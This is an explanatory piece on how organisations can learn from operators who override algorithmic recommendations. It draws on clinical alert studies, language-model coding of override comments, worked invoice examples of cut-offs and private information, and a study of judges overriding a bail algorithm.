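*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes this routine at the same group, by then called Mass General Brigham, and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Between January 2019 and June 2022, doctors and other staff left 623,270 override comments on about 47 million alerts. Both sites also put three clickable faces on each alert, from smiling to frowning, with a box for feedback. Staff left only 2,639 comments in those boxes but clearly meant them as feedback, whereas many override comments were notes about the patient.

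One override comment, "already received beta blocker", uncovered a fault in an alert for heart surgery. Carvedilol was missing from the list of beta blockers again, and adding it cut the alerts by 97%. In another case, someone changed a rule to fire for every adult in order to take a screenshot, and the change went live by mistake. Complaints arrived through the faces within minutes, and the team fixed the rule within four hours, after it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. Override comments would not have reached the team until the next day.

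Rubins and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often comments lead to repairs. A random sample of 200 comments, half from each channel, gives a better idea of the mix. About 31% were objections that the alert should not have appeared, either because it was plainly wrong or because the relevant fact was recorded where the software couldn't read it. In 14%, the alert had gone to the wrong person, and 22% described an exception for that patient.

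The study left out predictive models, and its findings only partly apply to them. A fixed rule is broken if it fires when its own conditions aren't met, and one good comment can prove that. But a clerk who writes "nothing wrong with this one" about an invoice scored 0.6 can be right without the model being wrong, as with the freight invoices. Comments that identify a bad input, such as "price list is from 2024", are the most likely to help, because a developer can check them against the saved inputs without knowing whether the invoice was faulty.

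### Using language models to read comments

Vanderbilt collected 85,886 comments in one year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could summarise such comments. They took 3,919 comments on eight alerts, and two physicians and GPT-4 each wrote a summary for every alert. Five experts then rated all 24 summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

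The experts rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete, at 3.4 compared with 2.7 for the physicians'. Accuracy was 4.5 for both, and clarity was almost the same. The abstract also reports a significant advantage in usefulness, but the scores were 4.0 and 3.9, and the p-value of 0.011 is above the paper's threshold of 0.01. The study didn't test whether anyone improved an alert by using the summaries. The prompt also asked for the "key reasons", and a summary of common complaints could easily leave out the single comment about carvedilol.

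Sorting each comment into a category avoids some of that risk, because every comment stays in the data. Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, tried this at Stanford Hospital with 778 notes that staff had written after an AI system warned that a patient might be deteriorating. The notes described causes and actions rather than reasons for overrides, but they were similarly short and messy, and the researchers discarded 153 as uninformative. GPT-5 sorted the usable notes into categories that clinicians had drawn up. It agreed with a human coder on 82% of the notes about causes and 83% of those about actions (kappas of 0.76 and 0.78).

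Those figures came after considerable tuning. With a bare instruction, the kappa for notes about actions was 0.42 on a test sample, and it rose to 0.73 when the researchers told the model what the notes were and what role to take. Pasting the notes in as plain text also gave higher kappas (roughly 0.6 to 0.7) than uploading them as a spreadsheet (0.2 to 0.4). A firm that uses a language model this way should have a person code a fresh sample by hand from time to time, particularly after changing the model or the prompt.

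### A workable set of reasons

The invoice firm can test a reason code by asking whether anyone would act differently on seeing it. "Physician approved override" fails that test. If two codes lead to the same action, the firm can merge them, which keeps the menu short enough to read at a glance. Five codes and an option to skip would probably be enough.

| Code | What the firm does next |
|---|---|
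| The system's data is wrong | Compares the saved inputs with the original documents and corrects the source |
| I have information the system lacks | Records where the information came from and considers adding it to the model's inputs |
| Same facts, different judgement | Gives the invoice to a second clerk, who sees neither the recommendation nor the decision |
| A policy or instruction requires this | Confirms it with whoever set the policy and leaves the model's score alone |
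| Not decided yet | Returns the invoice to the clerk on a set date and counts her later decision |
| Skip | Nothing, unless the case falls into the interview sample |

These codes sort overrides by what to do about them, and a full account of why people disagree needs finer distinctions. The list includes "Not decided yet" because of the blood-pressure alert. The option to skip should reduce false answers, since a clerk in a hurry who has to choose may just pick whatever is at the top. A blank is easier to deal with than a false "system's data is wrong", which would send someone to check a price list unnecessarily.

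An optional text box should be visible beside the menu. With 120 overrides a month, one person can read every comment without help from software. That person should also reply, as the teams in Boston and Nashville try to do with the feedback they investigate, so that clerks know somebody reads their comments. Reasons that clerks type often can go on the menu, as Catho and colleagues recommend.

Codes and comments will miss some reasons for overrides, so the firm should also interview clerks about a random sample of them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system. In April 2023, overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply. Dashboards showed the rise but not its cause, and a technical group found no error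 in the alert's logic and no change to the software. Interviews with people who worked with the alert revealed several factors, including that the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.

Each interview can be short. Within a day or two of the override, someone shows the clerk the saved record, asks why she decided as she did, and only then looks at the code she picked. If the firm does this for 30 of the month's 120 overrides and the code doesn't match the explanation in 12, its best estimate is that 40% of the codes are unreliable. With so few interviews, the true figure could be anywhere from about a quarter to well over half, so the firm should combine several months before relying on it. The interviewer should also talk to clerks who skipped the question, because their reasons may differ from those of clerks who answered. A clerk may still give a tidier reason than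 the one she acted on, especially to her manager, so someone else should do the interview.

If clerks keep giving the same unlisted reason, the firm can add a code for it and drop one that nobody uses. It should log the menu version with each override, just as it logs the model version. Otherwise, a fall in "same facts, different judgement" might look like an improvement in the model when clerks had only switched to the new code.

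## Why operators disagree with a recommendation

The code "same facts, different judgement" covers clerks who disagree for quite different reasons. One may have spotted a fault in the model, another may fear missing an error more than the firm does, and a third might decide differently if she saw the same invoice tomorrow. Across all the codes, an override can have at least seven causes:

- The model is wrong. It scores printing invoices at 0.3 although six in ten are faulty, and the clerk has noticed.
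- The clerk has *private information*, meaning facts that the model does not receive, such as what the carrier told her on the phone.
- She weighs the costs differently. She agrees that the chance of an error is 30% but thinks that is too high to pay.
- A rule decides the matter, for example that the firm always pays a certain supplier within two days.
- She has no time. A hold means a form and a phone call, and it is ten to five.
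- She lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the action. She has never queried a customs charge and would rather not start now.
- She misreads a figure, or her decisions vary from day to day for no particular reason. This is noise.

Only the first means that the model's probabilities are off, and a single override can have several causes at once.

### Five types and what each would change

Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types and give developers something different to update for each.

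| Type | Cause | What the developer updates | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not | The inputs, by adding the missing fact | The patient admits to not taking his medication |
| Judgement | Same information, different conclusion | The model of which action is best | An experienced doctor rejects a heart drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 |
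| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | Nothing; the override stays out of the training data | No time to counsel the patient at this visit |
| Protocol | A standing rule takes precedence | The description of the clinic's rules | A cardiologist has to sign off on the treatment |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | A separate model of each clinician's skill, which can trigger extra support | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient |

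The capability type is the most original of these. Singh and colleagues describe three clinicians who each receive a recommendation to start a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but doesn't trust himself to start the drug, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. The third clinician accepts, as she does with 95% of all recommendations. A simple count gives two in favour and one against, but only the experienced doctor's response is good evidence about the recommendation.

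If 35 of 50 clinicians override a recommended drug because they are unsure how to start it, a system that learns from the majority will stop recommending it, even though it is right for the patients. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias* and propose giving more weight to skilled clinicians' overrides. In their example, experienced doctors override the drug 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. They treat the experienced doctors' 15% as evidence about the recommendation and the rise to 80% as evidence about clinicians' skill. These rates, like their company's other figures, are illustrative, and the method had not yet been validated.

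Clinicians don't label their overrides by type, so a program has to infer the type from how the clinician's choice differs from the recommendation, what she has overridden before, what her colleagues do and any reason she gave. The skill estimate is the weak point because the system rates a clinician as capable if its own model of the best action predicts her behaviour well. A doctor who often has information the system lacks would be hard to predict and could look incompetent. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes.

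The five types also leave out noise and have no separate category for disagreements about how serious each error is. If a doctor agreed about the risks but worried more about a missed diagnosis, the disagreement would count as a judgement override. That can work in this framework because its model scores the overall value of each action, including how serious the possible errors are. The invoice system keeps its probability separate from its cut-off, so its developer needs to know which of the two the clerk disputes.

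### Two probabilities and two cut-offs

The system recommends holding an invoice when $p$, the model's probability that the invoice is faulty, is above the system's cut-off $t$. The clerk holds the invoice when her own probability $q$ is above her cut-off $u$. She overrides the system whenever these two rules give different results, so they can disagree because of the probability, the cut-off or both.

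The best cut-off depends only on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm, here a needless hold, and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, here a faulty invoice that the firm pays. If the invoice is faulty with probability $q$, holding it has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_F$ and paying it has an expected cost of $q\,C_M$. Holding is cheaper when

$$(1-q)\,C_F < q\,C_M, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

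McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same cut-off for judges and doctors. The cut-off is a probability of 0.5 if the two errors cost the same, and 0.2 if a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example with this four-to-one ratio. A false alarm costs 20, a miss costs 80 and the probability is 0.30, so the expected cost is 14 for acting and 24 for not acting.

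Right decisions can cost money too. Suppose that checking any held invoice takes €20 of staff time, holding a sound one also costs €20 in the supplier's goodwill, and paying a faulty one costs €180. A needless hold then costs €40 more than paying would have, and a miss costs €160 more than holding would have, so the cut-off is 40/(40 + 160), or 0.2. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that the costs of all four outcomes reduce to a single number in this way, as long as the right decision always costs less than the wrong one.

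#### A clerk with different costs

Suppose a model estimates the probability that each invoice contains an error. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated and the clerk accepts them, but she thinks a missed error is four times as costly as a needless check. She therefore wants to check every invoice scored above 0.2, while the system recommends checking only those above 0.5, so she overrides it on every invoice scored between the two.

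Suppose the system recommends paying 100 invoices scored 0.3, which would let 30 faulty ones through. The clerk holds them all, which means 70 needless checks. If a missed error costs four times as much as a needless check, her policy costs as much as 70 checks and the system's as much as 120. If the two mistakes cost the same, hers still costs 70 but the system's costs only 30. The disagreement is about how much a missed error costs the firm, which the model's scores don't measure.

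A developer could stop these overrides by raising the scores from 0.3 to 0.55, but the model would then predict a 55% chance of error for invoices that are faulty 30% of the time. The firm should lower the cut-off to 0.2 if the clerk is right about the costs, or have someone explain its costs to her if she is wrong. It should not judge her by how many of the held invoices prove faulty, since 70 of the 100 are sound even if her policy is cheaper.

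An operator may also weigh consequences for herself or her employer that have little to do with the case. Singh and colleagues note that when doctors refer patients to a specialist, a clinic paid per visit earns more and the doctor avoids some liability. McLaughlin and Spiess model an operator who faces an extra penalty if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong, perhaps because her manager audits such cases. Suppose the two mistakes cost the firm the same and the penalty equals the cost of a mistake. The clerk's cut-off then falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the system recommends a hold, and rises to 2/3 when it recommends payment. If she puts the chance of an error between 1/3 and 2/3, she follows the recommendation, however good her own information is.

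#### A clerk with private information

A second clerk uses the same costs as the firm and the same cut-off of 0.5, but she calls the supplier about each of the 100 invoices scored 0.3. Suppose the calls lead her to doubt 18 of the 30 faulty invoices and 7 of the 70 sound ones.

| Result of the call | Invoices | Faulty | Her probability | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts | 25 | 18 | 0.72 | Hold |
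| No doubts | 75 | 12 | 0.16 | Pay |
| All | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | |

She overrides the system 25 times and makes 19 mistakes (12 misses and 7 needless holds), compared with the 30 she would have made by following it. As with the freight invoices, the model is perfectly calibrated, but after the calls she can partly distinguish cases that it can't. She was right to override the system even in the seven cases that proved sound, because 0.72 was the best estimate she had.

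McLaughlin and Spiess give an extreme example of how much it can help to combine a person's information with a machine's. Each receives a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad whenever the two numbers add up to at least 1. If the machine's number is 0.3, the outcome is bad when the person's is 0.7 or more, which happens 30% of the time. The machine can therefore report its own number as the probability of a bad outcome and be perfectly calibrated. Suppose it recommends caution when its number is above 0.5, and the two kinds of mistake are equally serious. The person does best to override a recommendation of caution when her number is below 0.25, and the opposite recommendation when it is above 0.75. She then overrides a quarter of all recommendations and is right three times in four, which reduces mistakes from 25% of cases to 12.5%.

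If the machine also displayed its number, the operator could add it to her own and never be wrong, but she would still override a quarter of the recommendations. The expected override rate is therefore 25% both for an operator who errs in one case in eight and for one who never errs.

Combining private information with a calibrated score can be hard, as another invented example shows. The clerk is suspicious of half the invoices at each score, and the table gives the share that are faulty.

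| Model's score | Clerk finds nothing odd | Clerk is suspicious | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 60% |

The model is calibrated, and the clerk's suspicions are also a good guide, since 75% of the invoices she suspects are faulty, compared with 25% of the others. But among the invoices she suspects, those scored 0.4 are faulty more often than those scored 0.6. At 0.6 she may be reacting to an odd price already reflected in the score, while at 0.4 she may have noticed something that isn't in the model's data. If she has time to check only some of them, she would find more faults by starting with the lower scores, even though starting with the higher ones seems sensible.

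Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that in some situations no operator who trusts higher scores more can make the best decisions, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. They propose building scores that rise with the true risk at every level of the operator's own confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that operators can learn more efficiently how best to use such scores.

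### Why a log of acceptances and overrides is not enough

Suppose one clerk agrees with the model's probabilities but holds any invoice with a probability of error above 0.2, while the firm's cut-off is 0.5. A second clerk uses the firm's cut-off but overestimates every risk, multiplying the odds of an error by four, so she treats a probability of 0.2 (odds of one to four) as 0.5 (even odds). Both clerks hold every invoice the model scores above 0.2 and pay the rest, so their logs will be identical however many invoices they handle. Yet the firm should discuss costs with the first clerk and show the second how often such invoices turn out to be faulty.

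*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any pattern of behaviour is compatible with any set of goals, given a suitable account of how the person turns goals into actions. A clerk who wants to catch errors and is good at it behaves exactly like one who wants to let errors through and always does the opposite of what would achieve that. Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the second account, because it is about as simple as the first. Ruling it out requires an assumption from outside the data. It is safe enough to assume that clerks want to catch errors, but much less safe to assume that they estimate probabilities well.

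Operators may also misunderstand the system. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, study a program that learns by trial and error how to advise a person. They compare the effects of private information and *opacity*, which in their model means that neither side knows the other's possible decision rules. In the worst case, either obstacle alone makes learning far harder, and by the same amount. If neither is present and the operator follows one fixed rule, going from 100 candidate ways of giving advice to 10,000 multiplies their bound on the program's losses by about 1.4. With either obstacle, the same increase multiplies the worst-case bound by ten. Real systems may do better than the worst case, but the result gives developers a reason to collect more than the operator's final decision.

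### Data that can separate the causes

The firm can ask the clerk for her own probability estimate, show her the same invoice again, and compare her with her colleagues. Each cause of disagreement should produce a different pattern in the results, at least when it is the only cause.

| Cause | Her own probability | The same invoice again | Other clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Differs from the score | Same decision | Differ from the model in the same direction |
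| Private information | Differs from the score | Same decision if she has the same facts | Agree with her once they have the facts |
| Different costs | Matches the score | Same decision | Decide according to their own cut-offs |
| Rule | May match the score | Same decision | Make the same override |
| Lack of time | May match the score | May change on a quiet day | Also override more when busy |
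| Lack of skill or confidence | May match the score | Same decision until she has had training or help | Experienced clerks accept |
| Noise | May vary | Often a different decision | No common pattern |

#### The operator's own probability

The firm should ask the clerk to estimate the chance of an error before she sees the recommendation, or she may repeat the model's score. Asking about every invoice would slow the work down, so a random sample is more practical. If she and the model both give an invoice 0.3 and she holds it against the recommendation, she disagrees for some reason other than the chance of an error. If she gives it 0.8 and the model gives it 0.3, the disagreement is about that chance. After a few hundred answers, the firm can also check whether her estimates are calibrated, which would reveal a clerk who exaggerates every risk.

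Her cut-off can then be estimated from her decisions. Laidlaw and Russell show that a consistent decision-maker's cut-off lies at the probability where her decisions switch. If the clerk pays every invoice with a probability up to 0.18 and holds every invoice from 0.22, her cut-off is somewhere in between. This works only if she sees enough invoices near her cut-off. If every invoice had a probability of 0.02 or 0.98, clerks with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.7 would make the same decisions. With a steady supply of invoices near the cut-off, doubling the number of decisions roughly halves the error of the estimate.

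The method needs the probability given everything the clerk knows, so using the model's scores instead can give misleading results. The clerk who phoned suppliers paid some invoices scored 0.3 and held others with the same score, which would look inconsistent to anyone who had only the scores. Laidlaw and Russell extend the method to people who systematically ignore some of the evidence, but the extension requires further assumptions about which evidence they might be ignoring.

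#### Repeated cases

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who are *misaligned* with an algorithm, because they want different things, from people who are *noisy*, because they don't always recognise what they want. If a firm wants a cut-off of 0.5, a clerk who consistently uses 0.2 is misaligned, while one who aims for 0.5 but sometimes misses it is noisy. Looking at repeated decisions helps to tell them apart, because only the noisy clerk's cut-off varies.

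Suppose a clerk overrides a quarter of the system's recommendations to pay, and some weeks later the firm puts a random 40 of the invoices it recommended paying back into her queue without telling her. She should change her answer on about 15 of them if she overrides purely at random (2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%), and on none if she follows a fixed rule. The test fails if she remembers the invoices, or if her first decision relied on a phone call whose result she no longer has.

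Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also distinguish noise in an operator's confidence from noise in how she acts on it. A doctor may be equally confident about two patients but treat only one because resources are short. A firm can tell the two kinds of noise apart by recording the operator's probability with each decision. If the probability stays at 0.3 while the decision changes, that suggests a cause such as a busy afternoon.

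Song and colleagues also show that closer agreement isn't always an improvement. In their example, Alice prefers the first of three routes, then the second, then the third, but she confuses the first two one time in ten. If a map ranks the routes as she does and offers the top two, her chance of error stays the same. If it offers the first and third instead, she always chooses correctly, because the route she confuses with her favourite is no longer an option. This theoretical model concerns matters of taste, so it doesn't carry over directly to invoices, which are faulty or not whatever anyone prefers.

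#### Comparison between operators

Two clerks who see similar invoices can override at very different rates even if they weigh the costs the same way. In the earlier example of 100 invoices scored 0.3, suppose both clerks have a cut-off of 0.2. The first makes no calls, so her probability is 0.3 for every invoice and she holds all 100. The second phones the suppliers, arrives at 0.72 for 25 invoices and 0.16 for the rest, and holds only the 25. A manager who saw only their override rates, 100% and 25%, might conclude that the first clerk was far more cautious by temperament.

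Radiologists show a similar pattern. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studied how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia, which varies widely among them. According to the Microeconomic Insights summary, *The role of diagnostic skill*, radiologists seem to consider a missed diagnosis worse than treating a healthy patient, which leads the less skilled to diagnose more people. The data covered over 4 million potential cases, and differences in skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. The study concerns ordinary diagnoses, not responses to an AI system, but whenever one operator overrides more than another, the reason could likewise be a difference in skill or in how they weigh the two kinds of error.

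The comparison works because patients were assigned to radiologists more or less at random. If a firm sends its hardest invoices to senior clerks, a gap in override rates between senior and junior clerks may only reflect the difference in invoices. Similarly, the rise from 15% to 80% in Singh and colleagues' example may only reflect a difference in patients, unless the doctors and nurse practitioners see similar ones. Even random assignment only partly separates skill from preferences. If a clerk holds more invoices than a colleague and also misses more errors, she must be worse at telling faulty invoices from sound ones. If she holds more and misses fewer, she may have a lower cut-off for holding invoices, less information, or some of each.

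#### Signs of private information

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looked for private information in student advising at Georgia State University. Five advisers, supported by software that flagged students at risk, held 5,269 meetings during a randomised trial and recorded which of 20 interventions they used, such as sending a student to career counselling. Among students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm, the study compared those who received an intervention with those who did not. A difference in their later grades or enrolment might mean that the advisers had chosen students for reasons that were not in the data.

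Five interventions showed such a link, and Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of all interventions were plausibly targeted in this way. The advisers' notes support this because they mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances. But an intervention can also change a student's results, which would produce the same link even if the adviser had no private information. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The software's past risk scores were also unavailable, so nobody could check which interventions went against its advice.

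A mistake that all the operators share is even harder to detect. If every clerk overestimates the risk of invoices from one country, each will give a probability above the model's score, make the same decision when shown an invoice again, and agree with the others. The same pattern would appear if the model underestimated the risk, so the firm can tell whether the error is the clerks' or the model's only by checking how many of those invoices are faulty.

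## Whether an override shows that the model was wrong

A firm with thousands of overrides can't check every invoice behind them, so it has to decide how much weight to give the overrides it hasn't checked. An override is evidence of a wrong recommendation only if operators override wrong recommendations more often than correct ones, and the evidence is stronger when that difference is larger.

A well-calibrated model can also make a wrong recommendation. The clerk who phoned the suppliers was right to override the recommendation, even though the model was perfectly calibrated. To show that the model's probabilities needed correcting, the firm would have to find that the share of faulty invoices among those scored 0.3 differed from 30%.

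### What a single override is worth

*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) measured how often people depart from correct and incorrect recommendations. In two online tasks, 175 adults decided which of two similar animals, such as a leopard or a jaguar, a photograph showed, and which of two photographs contained more people. For 24 of the questions, participants saw a real model's recommendation, and the researchers chose the examples so that half of these recommendations were wrong. Participants departed from 9.5% of the correct recommendations and 28.7% of the incorrect ones.

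Bayes' rule converts these rates into the probability that an override marks an error. Write $W$ for a wrong recommendation, $C$ for a correct one and $O$ for an override. Then

$$\Pr(W \mid O) = \frac{\Pr(O \mid W)\,\Pr(W)}{\Pr(O \mid W)\,\Pr(W) + \Pr(O \mid C)\,\Pr(C)}.$$

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them are wrong. Operators who behave like the participants will override about 14 of the 50 wrong recommendations and about 90 of the 950 correct ones, so only 14% of their overrides will be of wrong recommendations. This percentage depends heavily on how many of the system's recommendations are wrong.

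| Wrong recommendations | Overrides of wrong ones, per 1,000 | Overrides of correct ones, per 1,000 | Share of overrides that mark an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 94 | 3% |
| 5% | 14 | 90 | 14% |
| 20% | 57 | 76 | 43% |
| 50% | 144 | 48 | 75% |

In the experiment itself, shown in the bottom line, three in four departures from the model were justified. If the same people with the same habits worked with a model that was wrong only 5% of the time, about one in seven of their departures would be justified.

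The calculation is quicker with odds. Participants were about three times as likely to depart from a wrong recommendation as from a correct one (28.7/9.5), so an override multiplies the odds that the recommendation was wrong by about three. This factor is the *likelihood ratio*. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the odds of an error are 1 to 19 before an override and about 3 to 19 after it. With a ratio of three, an overridden recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right only if more than about a quarter of all recommendations are wrong.

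The ratio was 2.4 for the animals and 3.7 for the crowds, which people were also better at judging without help (72% correct, compared with 59% for the animals). The ratio also depended on the kind of error. Some wrong recommendations came with a warning sign, such as a blurred photograph or a very low model probability for both answers. For the animals, participants departed from 28.4% of these but from only 15.4% of the wrong recommendations that looked normal, not much more than the 9.3% for correct ones. Overrides are therefore weakest as evidence about errors that look like ordinary output.

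The participants were laypeople doing two simple picture tasks, and they weren't paid extra for correct answers. They saw the same photographs as the model, so they had no private information. A clerk who can phone the supplier might have a much higher ratio, and one with 200 invoices in her queue might have a lower one. The table also assumes that people would keep overriding at the same rates if errors became rare, which they may not. The 14% and 43% illustrate the calculation, but a firm needs its own rates. To measure them, it has to check whether the model was right in some cases where operators accepted its recommendation and some where they overrode it.

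### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose the firm checks every invoice it holds and never looks again at the ones it pays. In the earlier example of 100 invoices scored 0.3, it checks the 25 that the clerk held after phoning the suppliers and finds 18 faulty. A developer with only these results will see a fault rate of 72% where the model predicted 30%, and will want to raise the score. But only 12 of the 75 invoices she paid are faulty, so the rate across all 100 is 30%, as the model predicted. The rate is higher among the held invoices because the clerk was good at picking out the faulty ones.

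The problem of *selective labels* arises when an organisation observes outcomes only for cases decided one way. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its loan officers turn away the riskiest applicants at each score, those who get loans will repay more often than the model predicted, and the model will look too pessimistic. A court learns whether a defendant would have turned up for trial only if the judge releases him, so when a judge detains someone against the recommendation, nobody can find out whether the judge was right.

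One remedy is a *random audit*, in which the firm finds the true answer for a randomly chosen sample of cases, whatever the operator decided. In the month with 1,000 recommendations, it could check 60 of the 120 that clerks overrode and 60 of the 880 that they accepted. Suppose 27 of the overridden recommendations and 6 of the accepted ones prove wrong. Scaled up to the whole month, that gives:

| Recommendation | Overridden | Accepted | All |
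|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 54 | 88 | 142 |
| Correct | 66 | 792 | 858 |
| All | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Clerks overrode 54 of the 142 wrong recommendations (38%) and 66 of the 858 correct ones (7.7%), so the likelihood ratio is about five. If the firm had audited only the overrides, it would know that 45% of them marked an error but not that the figure for accepted recommendations was 10%. The estimate is still rough. Six errors in 60 are compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 5% to 20%, and that uncertainty alone puts the ratio anywhere from under three to nearly eight. (Seeded cases, which are known errors planted among real recommendations, would give the 38% without an audit, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones.)

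Audits are easy for invoices because a paid invoice can still be compared with the order. To audit its loan decisions, a bank would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and absorb the losses. A court can hardly release defendants at random to audit its own decisions.

*Blind second review* judges an override against another person's opinion instead of the outcome. A second person decides the case from the saved inputs without seeing the recommendation or the first operator's decision. This is often the only option when no outcome will show which decision was right, as when a doctor chooses between two acceptable drugs. The reviewer should receive a mix of accepted and overridden cases so that she can't assume every case was overridden. But she can make the same mistakes as the first operator, and she won't know about information missing from the saved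 inputs, such as what a carrier said on the phone, unless someone wrote it down.

The third remedy is *quasi-random assignment* of cases to operators. If chance largely determines who handles which case, strict and lenient operators receive much the same mix of cases. The outcomes of cases that lenient operators let through then indicate what would have happened to similar cases that strict operators stopped. An organisation may already have the necessary data, but the method requires many operators and cases, and it can assess only groups of decisions, not individual overrides.

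### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used quasi-random assignment to study bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same headline result, and the detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper.

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for being arrested again, and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm recommended detention for anyone with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. By law, judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed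 court date or a new arrest.

#### Comparison at equal release rates

A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may see more misconduct just because her cut-off is different. To remove this effect, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80 defendants in 100, they compare her choices with releasing the 80 who have the lowest risk scores.

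Suppose that she and the algorithm agree on 70 of the 80 people to release. The algorithm would also release ten people whom she detains, and she releases ten others instead. If three of the ten she releases commit misconduct and one of the ten she detains would have, her misconduct rate is 2/80, or 2.5 percentage points, higher than the algorithm's. A judge who overrides only because she prefers a different release rate makes no such swaps, so her misconduct rate is the same as the algorithm's.

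Nobody can observe what the ten people she detained would have done if released, because they are in jail. Angelova and colleagues tried assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have committed misconduct. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98% under these two assumptions. Researchers can't answer this question using only the records of who was released and what they did next.

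That source was the rota. About 60 judges took turns to staff a court that was open day and night, so within a given shift and period they saw similar defendants. The method has four steps:

1. Take all the defendants with risk scores up to some cut-off, and work out for each judge what share of them she released and how many of those committed misconduct.
2. Plot these two figures for the 62 judges, fit a line and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if the court released everyone up to that cut-off, as the algorithm would.
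3. Repeat with other cut-offs to get an estimate for the algorithm at every judge's release rate.
4. Subtract the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate from the judge's actual one.

#### What the judges' overrides achieved

On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate, with a standard error of 0.5. After correcting for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

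They also estimate that nearly 70% of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had released the same number of people at random. The standard error of that figure is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to over 95%. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Taken literally, this means that the people the judges detained were less risky than the people they released. But the 1.2-point gap is not much larger than the standard error of the second figure, which is 1.0.

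If the algorithm's developers had treated each override as a correction, they would mostly have made the algorithm worse. Using only overrides from judges who rarely overrode would not have solved the problem, because skilled and unskilled judges overrode at similar rates, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked alike in the algorithm's data. Former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group, but no other background characteristic, including years of experience and a law degree, had a statistically significant link to skill.

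The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Unskilled judges were much less likely than skilled ones to release defendants who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. Unskilled judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the skilled judges' rate barely changed.

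Angelova and colleagues then built a program to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. Skilled judges did better than the program that imitated them, and unskilled judges did worse than theirs, so whatever the judges added to those inputs improved the skilled group's decisions and worsened the unskilled group's. These differences in skill persisted, as a judge who was one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second half. An organisation that tracks outcomes could therefore give more weight to some operators' overrides than to others', though the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to rank them reliably.

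#### Objections to the bail study

The judges may have had aims other than minimising misconduct. A judge who worries about violent crime but doesn't much mind missed court dates would do badly on a measure that counts both equally, even if her predictions were excellent. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and got similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also split the cases by the defendant's race, age and education and by the severity of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. The judges didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, because those who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

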